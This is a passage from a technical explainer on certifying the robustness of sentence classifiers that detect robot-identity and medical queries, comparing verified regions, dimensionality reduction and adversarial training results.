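Clustering divides the large box into smaller ones. The k-means algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher then draws a box around each group and shrinks it if it still contains negative sentences. With 50 clusters, ERAN verified no boxes in either dataset. With 250, it verified 0.41% of the robot boxes (about one) and 4.08% of the medical boxes (about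 ten). The best robot result was 1.33%, with 100 clusters. The medical groups averaged only four queries with 250 clusters, but most of their boxes were still too large to verify. The study does not report the generalisability of the clustered boxes.

Rotating a box to line up with the points makes it tighter. Suppose a set of points forms a thin diagonal strip from (0, 0) to (1, 1), about 0.1 wide. The smallest upright box around it is roughly the unit square, with an area of 1. A box tilted by 45 degrees is about 1.4 long and 0.1 wide, with an area of about 0.14. In practice, researchers rotate the data instead of the box.

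To find the rotation, Casadio and colleagues put the embeddings into a matrix X with one row per sentence and apply singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the data extend along them. Multiplying X by V turns these directions into the coordinate axes. In ANTONIO, they do this while preparing the dataset, before drawing any boxes, so all the boxes share one set of axes. These axes may suit the data as a whole better than the few points in a particular box.

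Casadio and colleagues rotate all the regions in their 2025 study, including the cubes. They call the rotation effective but report no results without it, so its contribution to verifiability is unknown.

### Boxes around one sentence and its edits

A semantic hyper-rectangle is a box that encloses the embeddings of a sentence and several edited versions of it. For example, Casadio and colleagues start with "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and create six variants by edits such as deleting "me" or changing "are" to "were". The encoder turns each of the seven sentences into a vector, and the lowest and highest values in each of the 30 dimensions set the box's bounds. If the values run from 0.11 to 0.14 in one dimension and from −0.30 to 0.05 in another, the box is 0.03 wide in the first and 0.35 in the second. The original sentence's embedding need not be at the centre.

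When a box is built from edited versions of a sentence, the edits determine its size, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a half-width. The researcher still has to choose which edits to make and how many, and adding an edit may enlarge the box but never shrinks it. The method also assumes that the edits preserve the sentence's correct label, but some edits may change it.

The table compares these boxes with cubes of ε = 0.05 on the baseline classifier. Each volume is an average over all boxes of that type.

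| Region | Robot: average volume | Robot: verified by Marabou | Medical: average volume | Medical: verified by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.79% | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 37.96% |
| Box, word edits | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 11.69% | – | – |
| Box, Polyjuice rewrites | – | – | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 61.57% |
| Box, mixed character edits | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 4.88% | 7.7 × 10⁻³¹ | 64.03% |
| Box, deleted characters | 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ | 4.35% | 1.2 × 10⁻³² | 64.15% |
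| Box, inserted characters | 3.2 × 10⁻³¹ | 9.72% | 9.1 × 10⁻³³ | 64.65% |
| Box, replaced characters | 9.8 × 10⁻³¹ | 5.65% | 3.4 × 10⁻³¹ | 64.75% |
| Box, swapped characters | 1.6 × 10⁻³¹ | 8.07% | 3.4 × 10⁻³¹ | 64.36% |
| Box, repeated characters | 1.6 × 10⁻³¹ | 9.46% | 1.1 × 10⁻³² | 66.83% |

Every kind of semantic box passed more often than the cubes. ERAN showed the same overall pattern, with lower percentages. It verified between 0.87% and 2.63% of the robot boxes and between 37.49% and 50.09% of the medical ones. However, the ranking of the medical boxes differs between verifiers. The Polyjuice boxes have the highest verifiability according to ERAN and the lowest according to Marabou.

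Classifier errors on edited sentences partly explain the large gap between the datasets. No verifier can prove a box that contains even one misclassified edit, whatever its shape. The baseline classifier recognised 91.29% of the positive robot questions in the test set but only 71.86% of their edited versions. For the medical queries, the share fell only from 93.25% to 89.64%. Many robot boxes must therefore contain real sentences that the classifier gets wrong.

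### Shape or volume?

Casadio and colleagues attribute the advantage of semantic boxes partly to their volume and partly to their more precise shape. Their best evidence is that the word-edit boxes are slightly larger than the cubes on average but pass more than six times as often. The Polyjuice boxes have about 200 times the average volume of the cubes, yet their pass rate is almost 24 percentage points higher. Volume is also a poor predictor of which semantic boxes pass. The robot boxes for inserted characters and those for deleted characters have almost the same average volume, but Marabou verified more than twice as many of the insertion boxes.

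The shape of a region can matter as well as its size. For a linear classifier, the margin falls by up to |w₁|h₁ + … + |wₘ|hₘ within a box that extends hⱼ to either side of its centre in dimension j. Suppose the weights are 4 and −1 and the margin at the centre is 0.9. Within a square with a half-width of 0.2, the margin falls by up to 1.0, so the square fails the check. A rectangle with half-widths of 0.1 and 0.4 has the same area, but the margin falls by at most 0.8, so it passes.

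If the same rectangle's half-widths are swapped to 0.4 and 0.1, the score can drop by as much as 1.7 within it, and it fails the check by a wide margin. If all weights are equally large, the cube has the smallest worst-case drop of any box with the same volume. A fitted box therefore has an advantage only if the edits mostly move the embedding in directions where the classifier's weights are small. This is plausible for edits that preserve the meaning, but the study does not test it directly.

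Size could still be the explanation even when the average volumes match, because all cubes have the same volume while semantic boxes can vary enormously. If 99 boxes have a volume of 10⁻⁴⁰ and one has a volume of 10⁻²⁸, their average is 10⁻³⁰, the same as the cubes', but almost every box is far smaller than a cube. The boxes that pass may be mainly the small ones. A fairer test would compare each semantic box with a cube of the same volume around the same sentence.

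Volume also exaggerates differences in size. In 30 dimensions, a box with 200 times the volume of a cube has sides only about 19% longer on average (by the geometric mean). The comparison still favours the Polyjuice boxes over the cubes, but by less than the volumes suggest.

The evidence that semantic boxes contain more new sentences is weaker. On the robot data, the word-edit boxes contained 47.67% of the edited questions, compared with 38.47% for the cubes. But the test edits included the same six kinds of word change used to build the boxes. Some of these changes have few possible results in a short question, so a test sentence may be identical to one used to build the box. On the medical data, the Polyjuice boxes contained 28.74% of the edits and the cubes 28.49%, a difference of 28 sentences. These percentages also include sentences in boxes that failed.

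A later experiment in the same study counts only the boxes that passed verification. Casadio and colleagues built each box from up to 16 edits of mixed kinds, including rewrites by the language model Vicuna. For the baseline classifier, Marabou verified 2.56% of the robot boxes, which contained 2.85% of the test edits. For the medical data, the figures were 58.71% and 58.82%. The test edits appear to be the same ones used to build the boxes, because their numbers, 44,013 and 15,530, exactly match the numbers of edits generated for the positive sentences. If so, each test edit lies in its own box by construction, and the second percentage largely repeats the first.

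The semantic boxes therefore have a clear advantage in verifiability on both datasets and with both verifiers. It is still unclear how much of that advantage comes from their shape, and how well they cover sentences that were not used to build them.

The same experiment shows why a half-width or volume is meaningful only relative to its encoder. With two larger encoders, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, baseline verifiability fell to about 0.35% on the robot data and to between 11% and 13.5% on the medical data. Casadio and colleagues link this to the boxes' volumes, which were 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger than with the small encoder. But if an encoder multiplied all its embeddings by 10, every 30-dimensional box would become 10³⁰ times larger, and a classifier with correspondingly smaller weights would still give the same labels. Part of the difference in volume may come from this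 kind of scaling.

### What "adaptive" can mean

A method can adapt to a sentence by changing the search within a region, the shape of the region or its size. Only changes to the shape or size affect what a certificate covers.

Projected gradient descent usually moves every coordinate by the same amount γ in each step. This works badly in a box that is 0.2 wide in one dimension and 0.002 wide in another. With γ = 0.01, the search needs 20 steps to cross the wide dimension, but a single step overshoots the narrow one. Casadio and colleagues therefore adapt the step size in each dimension to the width of the box in that dimension. This makes the search for difficult vectors during training more efficient without changing the box.

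Semantic hyper-rectangles adapt the region to a sentence's edits without using the classifier. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same idea to sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into simpler features. By default, it verifies each sample within a region derived from that sample's paraphrases, and it uses uniform half-widths from 0.01 to 0.5 for comparison. Its proofs limit how far outputs can differ and do not concern a text classifier's label.

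A researcher can also keep the cube but look for the largest provable half-width at each point. The certificate's true limit at a centre v is

ε*(v) = the largest value such that N gives the label c to every vector in B(v, ε) for all ε below it.

Because smaller cubes lie inside larger ones, bisection can find this limit. The researcher starts with a half-width known to pass and one known to fail, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half of the interval where the result changes from pass to fail. The two-unit network used earlier to compare verifiers has a true limit of 0.35. A search starting from 0 and 1 finds that 0.5 fails, 0.25 passes, 0.375 fails and 0.3125 passes, so the limit must lie between 0.3125 and 0.375.

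Several recent papers use searches of this type. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes an algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the limit. A proof raises the lower bound, and the search ends when the bounds are close enough or the time runs out. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) deals with networks whose weights and activations can each take only two values. Its search starts from a small half-width, such as 1/255, doubles it after each proof, and begins averaging once an attempt fails. This search is meant to find test cases that are neither trivially true nor trivially false.

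The last steps of such a search are often the hardest. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a search on images that tried 20 half-widths between 0.001 and 0.4, then moved towards the limit from both sides in steps of 0.002. Each test could take up to an hour, and many timed out near the limit. When that happens, the search can only place the limit between the largest half-width proven to pass and the smallest shown to fail.

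The region size a search finds also depends on the verifier. On the two-unit network, a search using interval bound propagation would stop at 0.05. Searching between 0 and 0.4 to a precision of 0.001 takes nine tests per sentence, or more than 30,000 tests for 3,400 sentences.

Casadio and colleagues do not report the largest half-width at which robustness can be proved for each sentence, but they do report results at fixed half-widths. Robustness can be proved at 0.005 for at least 88.67% of the robot sentences, but Marabou proved it at 0.05 for only 1.79%, so the largest half-width these verifiers can prove lies between the two for most robot sentences. For the medical queries, Marabou proved robustness at 0.05 for 37.96%. Using 0.05 for every sentence therefore loses proofs that smaller cubes would allow, while using 0.005 makes the cubes around more than a third of the medical queries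 at least ten times narrower than necessary.

If each cube has its own half-width, verifiability stops being informative. A ReLU network's scores change continuously, so the certificate holds for every correctly labelled sentence with a positive margin if its cube is small enough. Researchers would have to report the distribution of half-widths and the certified coverage instead.

The size of the largest provable cube depends on the classifier's boundary, not on the sentence's meaning. A classifier that labelled every vector positive would pass at any half-width, even one large enough for the cube to contain all the negative sentences. One possible compromise is to keep the proportions of a semantic box, which come from the edits, and search for the largest scale at which the box passes. A researcher would still have to check which sentences the enlarged box contains.

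## What do more dimensions and more points change?

The cubes and semantic boxes compared so far have 30 dimensions, although the encoder produces 384 numbers for each sentence. In 2022, Casadio and colleagues first tried to verify boxes in all 384 dimensions, and every box around a group of sentences failed. More data did not solve the problem. A researcher can add training sentences, edits of a sentence, random vectors for training or random vectors for testing, and each has a different effect.

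### Boxes around a whole class

In 2022, Casadio and colleagues aimed to enclose the positive class in one or a few boxes and prove that the classifier labels everything inside them as positive. They built the boxes from the 1,904 positive sentences in the training set, tightened them by shrinking, clustering and rotation, and counted the sentences inside.

| Boxes | Training positives | Test positives | Test negatives | Test ambiguous |
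|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box around all positives | 100.00% | 74.26% | 7.25% | 28.43% |
| The same, rotated | 100.00% | 54.90% | 0.78% | 1.96% |
| One shrunken box | 8.19% | 5.15% | 0.00% | 1.96% |
| The same, rotated | 79.69% | 39.46% | 0.00% | 1.96% |
| 29 clusters | 100.00% | 15.20% | 0.00% | 0.98% |
| 4 clusters, rotated | 100.00% | 36.52% | 0.00% | 0.98% |

Rotation helped a great deal here. Shrinking the single unrotated box to exclude every negative sentence removed more than nine tenths of its positives, while the rotated box kept about four fifths of them. Clustering needed 4 rotated boxes to keep the negatives out, compared with 29 unrotated ones. But a tighter box misses more new sentences. The rotated box around all positives contained 55% of the test positives, compared with 74% for the unrotated one.

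The classifier had two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, and about 132,000 parameters, roughly 31 times as many as the basic classifier of 2025. It labelled 95–96% of the test sentences correctly, including every positive sentence inside the boxes. Even a linear classifier reached about 93%, so a flat boundary almost separates the classes. ERAN verified no boxes in 384 dimensions, although these conditions looked good for a proof and Casadio and colleagues tried 35 set-ups, varying the encoder, the number of layers, the length and type of training and the kind of box.

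Five of the 35 set-ups appear under the heading "Hypercubes around all points", which the text of the 2022 study does not explain. They used 1,000 samples, 10 search steps and a step size adapted to each dimension, and they also failed. The heading suggests one cube per sentence, but the rows list a shrunken box and sets of 50 to 250 clusters, so it is unclear what was new about these runs.

### Why separable classes do not make a box safe

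A flat boundary can separate two classes perfectly and still cut through the box around one class's points. Suppose two positive sentences lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the classifier's margin for "positive" is 0.5 − x₁ + x₂. The margin is 0.5 at both points and everywhere on the line between them. The smallest box around the points is the unit square. The margin at its corner (1, 0) is −0.5, so no verifier can certify the square, even though the classifier labels both sentences correctly.

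If all points lie on one side of a flat boundary, so does their convex hull, because a linear margin anywhere between two points is at least the smaller of the margins at the two ends. The corners of a box around the points may still fall on the other side. A box in 384 dimensions has 2³⁸⁴ corners, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵, and 1,904 sentences can lie near only a tiny fraction of them.

It is unknown whether the 2022 boxes contained counterexamples. ERAN may also have failed to find a proof because its bounds were loose, and Casadio and colleagues suspected that its method works poorly in 384 dimensions. They also blamed the volume of the boxes and the density of the data (how close together the sentences lie).

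### The largest cube that passed

For comparison, Casadio and colleagues ran ERAN on cubes around single positive sentences from the test set. The largest half-width they could verify was 0.001, while the closest sentences in the dataset were about 0.05 apart. In 2022, they therefore thought it unlikely that a cube small enough to verify would contain another valid sentence.

For sentences in the dataset, the geometry confirms this. The study does not say how it measured the distance of 0.05. Suppose it is the ordinary straight-line distance. The largest change in any coordinate is then smallest if the move is spread evenly over all 384, and even in that case each coordinate changes by

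0.05 / √384 ≈ 0.00255.

At least one coordinate must therefore change by 0.00255 or more, which is over two and a half times the half-width of the cube, so the neighbour lies outside the cube. It also lies outside if 0.05 is instead the largest difference in any single coordinate, because 0.05 is fifty times the half-width.

The dataset contains near-duplicates, such as "who am i chatting with" and "who am i chatting with?". If the reported minimum includes these pairs, even dropping the question mark moves the embedding out of the cube. Changing capital letters, however, does not affect the embedding, so a cube of any size contains the edited sentence's embedding. In 2025, Casadio and colleagues left such edits out for this reason.

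### Corners and volumes

A cube changes its character as the number of dimensions m grows:

| Property of an ε-cube | m = 2 | m = 30 | m = 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of corners, 2ᵐ | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 3.9 × 10¹¹⁵ |
| Distance from centre to nearest wall | ε | ε | ε |
| Distance from centre to corner, ε√m | 1.4ε | 5.5ε | 19.6ε |
| Volume for ε = 0.005, (2ε)ᵐ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁶⁸ |

As the number of dimensions grows, the walls of the cube stay at distance ε from its centre, but the corners move further away. A disc that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it, while a ball that touches every wall of a 30-dimensional cube fills only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it. Nearly all of the volume a verifier has to check is therefore more than ε from the centre in a straight line.

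The volumes in the 2025 study agree with the formula (2ε)ᵐ, but one in the 2022 study does not. That study gives 1.02 × 10⁻¹¹⁴⁹ for the cubes with ε = 0.001, but just one such cube has a volume of 0.002³⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰³⁷. The published figure equals 1,020 × 0.001³⁸⁴, so Casadio and colleagues seem to have used ε instead of 2ε as the side length and added up the volumes of 1,020 cubes. The percentages in their table of boxes fit a test set of 1,020 sentences, but the text describes cubes around positive sentences only, and the set has just 408 of those (510 with the ambiguous ones).

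Even after the correction, the larger boxes have a reported volume of 6.62 × 10⁻³²⁰, about 717 orders of magnitude greater than that of the cubes. Casadio and colleagues see this gap as part of the explanation, since nobody had verified regions so many orders of magnitude larger than the usual ones. But the gap is this large mainly because there are 384 dimensions. The average side (the geometric mean, or 384th root of the volume) is about 0.15 for the larger boxes and 0.002 for the cubes, which makes the boxes about 74 times as wide.

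Volumes are even less informative when the number of dimensions differs. The study mentions ε = 0.1 as a typical half-width for a network trained on pictures of clothing. A cube with that half-width has sides of 0.2 and, in 784 dimensions (one per pixel), a volume of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. It is wider than the text boxes, yet its volume is 228 orders of magnitude smaller. The widths are not directly comparable either, since pixel brightness and embedding coordinates are on different scales. Whether a proof exists depends on how far the margin can fall inside the region.

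### From 384 numbers to 30

The first successes came after Casadio and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 30 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). Like the rotation described earlier, PCA orders perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them, but it keeps only the first few. Let μ be the average embedding and U the 384 × 30 matrix whose columns are the first 30 directions. The classifier then receives

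z = Uᵀ(x − μ)

instead of the embedding x.

ERAN now verified two boxes, containing 6 and 3 positive sentences. The sentences in each box are almost identical. The smaller box contains "who am i chatting with?", the same question without its question mark, and a version that misspells "with" as "iwth". Casadio and colleagues describe this as a small success against character-level attacks. It depended on training for robustness, because the ordinary networks failed on both boxes. The researchers do not report how many boxes failed in 30 dimensions or how accurate the classifiers were after the reduction.

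The 2025 study gives the classifier's input size as 30 but does not name the reduction method. It was almost certainly PCA, because the study's robot results match those in the ANTONIO paper to the last digit. In that paper, Casadio and colleagues' program rotates the 384-dimensional embeddings and then applies PCA, though they do not give the number of components.

If the data was rotated before PCA, the rotation had no effect on the final 30 numbers, except possibly to change some of their signs, because PCA finds the same directions in the data however it has been rotated. So although rotation has a large benefit in 384 dimensions, it adds no separate benefit in 30, where PCA already aligns the axes with the data.

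Reducing the dimensions also changes what a certificate covers. A verified cube around a reduced embedding z₀ corresponds to this set of original embeddings:

{ x ∈ ℝ³⁸⁴ : each coordinate of Uᵀ(x − μ) differs from that of z₀ by at most ε }.

The condition limits x in 30 directions and leaves the other 354 free. A region verified after PCA is therefore unbounded in the original space, however small its 30-dimensional volume. Similarly, if PCA reduced three dimensions to two, a verified square would correspond to an infinitely long square column in the original space. The certificate would hold along the entire column because the classifier never receives the discarded coordinate.

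This helps if an edit mostly changes the discarded coordinates, because changes to them cannot affect the label, but it hurts if those coordinates carry meaning. Suppose a positive sentence lies at (0.3, 0) and a negative one at (0.3, 0.8), and the reduction keeps only the first coordinate. Both sentences become 0.3, so every region that contains one contains the other, and the classifier must mislabel one of them. PCA selects directions by how much the embeddings vary along them, without using the labels, so it can discard a small difference that matters for the label. The loss seems modest on the robot questions, where the classifiers with 384 inputs reached 95–96% accuracy and the much smaller baseline classifier with 30 inputs reached 93.57%.

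With fewer dimensions, a cube of the same half-width can also include sentences further from its centre. Projection never lengthens a straight-line distance, so a 30-dimensional cube with ε = 0.05 contains every sentence whose original embedding lies within 0.05 of the centre. That would include the closest neighbours in the dataset. The 384-dimensional cube with ε = 0.001 is guaranteed to include a sentence only if its embedding lies within 0.001 of the centre.

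Proofs also become easier with fewer dimensions. In a linear classifier, the margin can fall by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length W, this sum can be as large as W√m in m dimensions, so for the same ε and W, going from 384 dimensions to 30 lowers the largest possible fall by a factor of about 3.6. In 30 dimensions, ERAN verified most robot cubes at ε = 0.005, five times the largest half-width of 2022. The reduction in dimensions may account for much of this, but the 2025 classifier was also smaller and had one hidden layer instead of two. Neither study reports results for any number of dimensions between 30 and 384, and Casadio and colleagues listed the best number as an open question in 2022.

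They also planned to try kernel PCA and t-SNE, which can follow curved patterns in the data. Standard t-SNE only arranges a fixed set of points and has no rule for placing a new one, so a chatbot could not use it on a question a user has just typed.

### More training sentences

Each additional positive sentence can have its own cube. If the existing cubes and the classifier stay the same, the new cube can only add to the set of covered vectors. But the number of cubes needed to fill a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Cubes with ε = 0.05 have sides of 0.1, so filling a unit cube takes 10 of them in one dimension, 100 in two and 10ᵈ in d dimensions, which is 10³⁰ for d = 30.

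Casadio and colleagues call the box that encloses all sentences in a dataset the "training embedding space", and they report that its volume is 6.14 × 10⁻⁵ for the robot questions. Filling it would take at least 6 × 10²⁵ cubes, but the study uses about 3,000. Collecting more data hardly changes this, because halving the typical distance to the nearest training sentence takes about 2ᵈ times as many sentences in d dimensions, or about a billion times as many in 30.

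These figures assume that sentences are spread evenly through the space, which they are not. If the robot questions all lay close to a five-dimensional surface, something like 10⁵ cubes could cover them. With ε = 0.05, 38% of the edited robot questions fell inside the cubes, which shows that edits stay close to their originals. Neither study measured how quickly cubes would cover questions that other people word independently.

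For boxes around a whole class, adding training sentences can make things worse. Each new positive example outside the box enlarges it, and each new negative example inside the box forces another cut.

### More edits of one sentence

An extra edit never shrinks a semantic hyper-rectangle, so it can make a true certificate false, but not the reverse.

A box also contains far more than the points that define it. For example, a sentence and six edits of it, embedded in 30 dimensions, give seven points. Their convex hull has at most six dimensions, so its 30-dimensional volume is zero. The box around them has positive volume unless all seven points share the same value in some coordinate. The box has more than a billion corners, at most seven of which are embeddings of the sentences.

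Suppose each coordinate of the edits' embeddings is spread evenly over some interval, independently of the others. On average, n points span a fraction (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the interval, which is 75% for 7 points and 89% for 17. In 30 dimensions, going from 7 to 17 points multiplies the box's average volume by about 160, although each side grows by only 19%. The real boxes show the same tendency. In the 2025 study, boxes built from mixed character edits were larger on average than those built from any single kind, on both datasets. When Casadio and colleagues removed edits whose embeddings pointed in a very different direction from the original's, the boxes shrank by several orders of magnitude.

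The number of dimensions also determines how many edits a box needs before it is likely to contain the next one. Suppose a program generates n + 1 edits independently by the same random process, and the first n define the box. In any one dimension, the last edit has a chance of at most 1/(n + 1) of lying below all the others, and the same chance of lying above them. Adding these chances over m dimensions gives

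chance that the new edit falls outside the box ≤ 2m/(n + 1).

Bringing this limit down to 10% takes 599 edits in 30 dimensions and 7,679 in 384 dimensions. With 7 edits in 30 dimensions, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The true chance may be much lower than the limit, because coordinates tend to vary together.

The 2022 boxes allow a rough check of the formula, using sentences instead of edits. For 1,904 training positives in 384 dimensions, the limit on the expected share of new positives outside the box is 768/1,905, or about 40%. Of the test positives, 26% fell outside the unrotated box. For the rotated box the share was 45%, but the formula does not apply there because the training sentences also determined the axes. In 30 dimensions with fixed axes, the limit for the same number of sentences would be about 3%. With fewer dimensions, a box learned from the same data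 contains more new positives, though it may also contain more negatives.

### More random vectors in training

In 2022, Casadio and colleagues also tried to teach the classifier the shape of the boxes. They labelled random vectors inside the boxes as positive, and others outside the boxes but within the range of the training data as negative. They used 100,000 vectors per class, far more than the number of real sentences. Accuracy fell by only about 1%, but ERAN still could not verify any box.

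Casadio and colleagues regard the small drop in accuracy as further proof that the boxes enclose the classes correctly. It does show that treating the inside of the boxes as positive hardly conflicts with the labels of real sentences, but it is much weaker evidence about the corners. Cutting a 384-dimensional box in half along every dimension gives about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ pieces, one for each corner. A sample of 100,000 vectors can land in at most 100,000 of these pieces, and the classifier has to generalise correctly to all the others.

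The negative samples have a similar weakness. Suppose a box is 90% as wide as the surrounding space in every dimension. A random vector from that space lies outside the box in about 38 of the 384 dimensions. Random sampling almost never produces a vector just beyond a single wall, so the classifier learns little about where the box ends. Training that uses PGD to search for difficult vectors partly avoids this problem.

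### More random vectors in testing

Random testing can estimate how much of a region the classifier mislabels, but a certificate requires that it mislabel none of it. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 1,000 vectors drawn at random from a cube. If it mislabeled a share p of the cube's volume, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the classifier mislabels less than about 0.3% of the cube. A million correctly labeled samples would lower this limit to about 0.0003%.

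In many dimensions, a region with only 0.3% of a hypercube's volume can span most of the hypercube's width. A smaller cube with that volume has sides 82% as long as the original's in 30 dimensions and 98.5% as long in 384.

A linear example shows why random points miss the worst cases. Suppose all 384 weights are equal to 1 and the margin at the centre is 100ε. For a random point in the cube, each coordinate shifts the margin by some amount between −ε and ε. Most of these shifts cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of

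ε√(384/3) ≈ 11.3ε.

The label changes only if the total reaches −100ε, almost nine standard deviations below zero. Fewer than one random point in 10¹⁸ does this, so a tester who tried a million points a second would need more than 30,000 years on average to find one. The certificate is still false, because moving every coordinate down by 0.27ε is enough to change the label. At the worst corner, the margin falls by 384ε, well past the 100ε needed. A search that follows the slope of the margin finds this direction at once.

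The worst fall is 9.5 times the standard deviation in 30 dimensions and 34 times in 384, so random testing becomes more misleading as dimensions are added. In practice, sampling gave overly favourable results for the group's 2021 image classifiers and in SobolBox's false reports at the 2025 competition.

Sampling can support a guarantee about an average. Randomised smoothing does this by using samples to estimate how often each label occurs under random noise. Casadio and colleagues say the chance that such a guarantee is wrong is typically 0.01%. However, α, the usual symbol for the permitted chance of error, ranges from 0.1% to 5% across six of the text smoothing methods in their review, which use 5,000 to about 30,000 samples.

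### How much of the space the regions cover

The 2025 study compares the total volume of its regions with that of the training embedding space. For the robot data, the results can also be compared with the regions' average width and the share of edited questions that fall inside them. The average widths are geometric means. These widths and the shrunken box's share of volume were calculated from the published volumes.

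| Regions (robot data) | Share of volume | Width relative to the space | Edited questions inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | 1.4% | 1.95% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 4.7 × 10⁻²³ | 14% | 38.47% |
| Word-edit boxes | 6.0 × 10⁻²³ | 14% | 47.67% |
| One shrunken box | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 64% | 50.91% |

On the medical data, the shares of volume are 6.9 × 10⁻⁵³ and 6.9 × 10⁻²³ for the two sizes of cube and 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ for the Polyjuice boxes. The study labels all these shares as percentages, but dividing the published volumes shows that they are fractions, so the correct percentages are a hundred times larger. The shares also include regions that failed verification and count overlapping parts more than once, so the verified share of the space is smaller.

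The total volume of the robot cubes implies that there are 2,890 of them. This equals the number of positive and ambiguous sentences left after removing the 510 in the test set, so the cubes probably surround the training and validation sentences. The edit count of 144,500 supports this, since it is 50 times 2,890. The Polyjuice total implies about 811 boxes instead of 989, and the study does not explain the difference.

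The cubes cover only a 4.7 × 10⁻²³ share of the space, although each is about a seventh as wide as the whole space. The box around the training data is nearly empty, because most of its corners are far from any sentence. Casadio and colleagues find it encouraging that such a tiny part of the space contains up to 47.67% of the edited questions, but this is mainly because the edits lie close to the sentences around which the cubes were drawn. Covering more of the space would be worthwhile only if the additional volume contained sentences.

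## Can training make more regions pass?

Whether a region passes depends on the classifier as well as the region, so developers can train a classifier to make more regions pass. In the 2025 study, Casadio and colleagues kept the cubes and semantic boxes unchanged and retrained the same small network in several ways. The best methods raised verifiability on the robot data about fourfold, but they also made the classifier more likely to answer "positive". With one large encoder, the retrained classifier labeled about two thirds of the negative test sentences positive.

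### Searching for the worst vector in a box

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its scores are for a labelled sentence. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the margin of the correct class. A large positive margin gives a loss near zero.

PGD training also lowers the loss at a difficult vector from the region around the sentence. The search for this vector starts at a point x(0) in the region S, such as the sentence's embedding, and repeats the step

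x(t+1) = proj_S[ x(t) + γ · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ].

Here y is the correct label. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each coordinate increases, and the sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1 (or 0 if the loss does not change). The step size γ, which can differ by dimension, sets how far the vector moves. The projection proj_S moves a vector that has left the region to the nearest point inside it. For a box, it sets any coordinate beyond a wall to the wall's value. After a fixed number of steps, the program adds the loss at the final vector to the ordinary loss and adjusts the weights to lower the total. It repeats the search in every pass through the data, because the vector with the highest loss changes as the weights change.

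The toy classifier labels a vector positive when x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.35, so g = x₁ − x₂ − 0.35. The embedding of "are you a robot?" is (0.30, −0.20), and its box runs from 0.20 to 0.35 horizontally and from −0.21 to −0.19 vertically. The margin at the embedding is 0.15 and the loss is 0.621. The loss rises when x₁ falls or x₂ rises, so the signs are (−1, +1). With γ = (0.06, 0.008), which is 40% of the box's width in each dimension, the first step reaches (0.24, −0.192), where the loss is 0.653. The second step reaches (0.18, −0.184), outside the box, so the projection moves it to the corner (0.20, −0.19). The margin there is 0.04, the lowest in the box, and the loss is 0.673.

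In 2022, Casadio and colleagues started the search from random vectors inside their large boxes. They were concerned that projection would leave the vectors only on the walls, so they made the step in each dimension a small fraction of the box's width. This concern was reasonable because a ReLU network can have its lowest margin in the interior. For a linear classifier, the search should end on the walls, because the lowest margin is at a corner.

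### Edited sentences and interval bounds

Data augmentation is a simpler method in which the developer adds edited sentences to the dataset before training, each with the original's label. Casadio and colleagues added five character edits, six word edits or five Polyjuice rewrites for each positive sentence. The classifier then learns the right label at a few more points in each box, but it isn't trained on the vectors between them.

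When training on interval bounds, the program computes a bound on the margin over the whole region at every step and lowers the loss at that bound. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, a 2025 paper, describes such methods as minimising the worst-case loss from word substitutions. The true worst loss cannot exceed the loss computed from the bounds. The loss found by PGD can be lower than the true worst loss, because the search may miss the worst vector.

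However, interval bounds can penalise a classifier that is already stable. The first two-unit network used to compare verifiers has a margin of 0.2 throughout the cube with ε = 0.1, so PGD finds the true worst loss, 0.598. The interval bound on the margin is −0.2, which gives a loss of 0.798. Interval training would therefore keep changing the network unnecessarily. In return, it produces networks that fast, simple bounds can verify. Casadio and colleagues review several text classifiers trained this way but did not try it on their own two datasets, so their results do not show whether it would do better than PGD there.

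### Results with Marabou

The tables show the percentage of regions that Marabou verified, along with accuracy on the original test sentences.

| Training (robot data) | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | Word-edit boxes | Mixed character boxes | Repeated-character boxes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.79% | 11.69% | 4.88% | 9.46% | 93.57% |
| Character edits added | 0.72% | 13.90% | 8.49% | 15.50% | 93.20% |
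| Word edits added | 0.24% | 11.30% | 3.87% | 8.84% | 94.59% |
| PGD in character boxes | 7.37% | 41.93% | 30.41% | 45.87% | 92.51% |
| PGD in word-edit boxes | 12.17% | 45.12% | 25.82% | 37.45% | 92.37% |
| PGD in cubes, ε = 0.05 | 18.46% | 41.93% | 21.99% | 32.83% | 92.24% |

| Training (medical data) | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | Polyjuice boxes | Mixed character boxes | Repeated-character boxes | Test accuracy |
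|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.96% | 61.57% | 64.03% | 66.83% | 94.49% |
| Character edits added | 1.14% | 49.65% | 37.05% | 42.47% | 93.46% |
| Polyjuice rewrites added | 5.77% | 38.22% | 39.00% | 44.22% | 93.19% |
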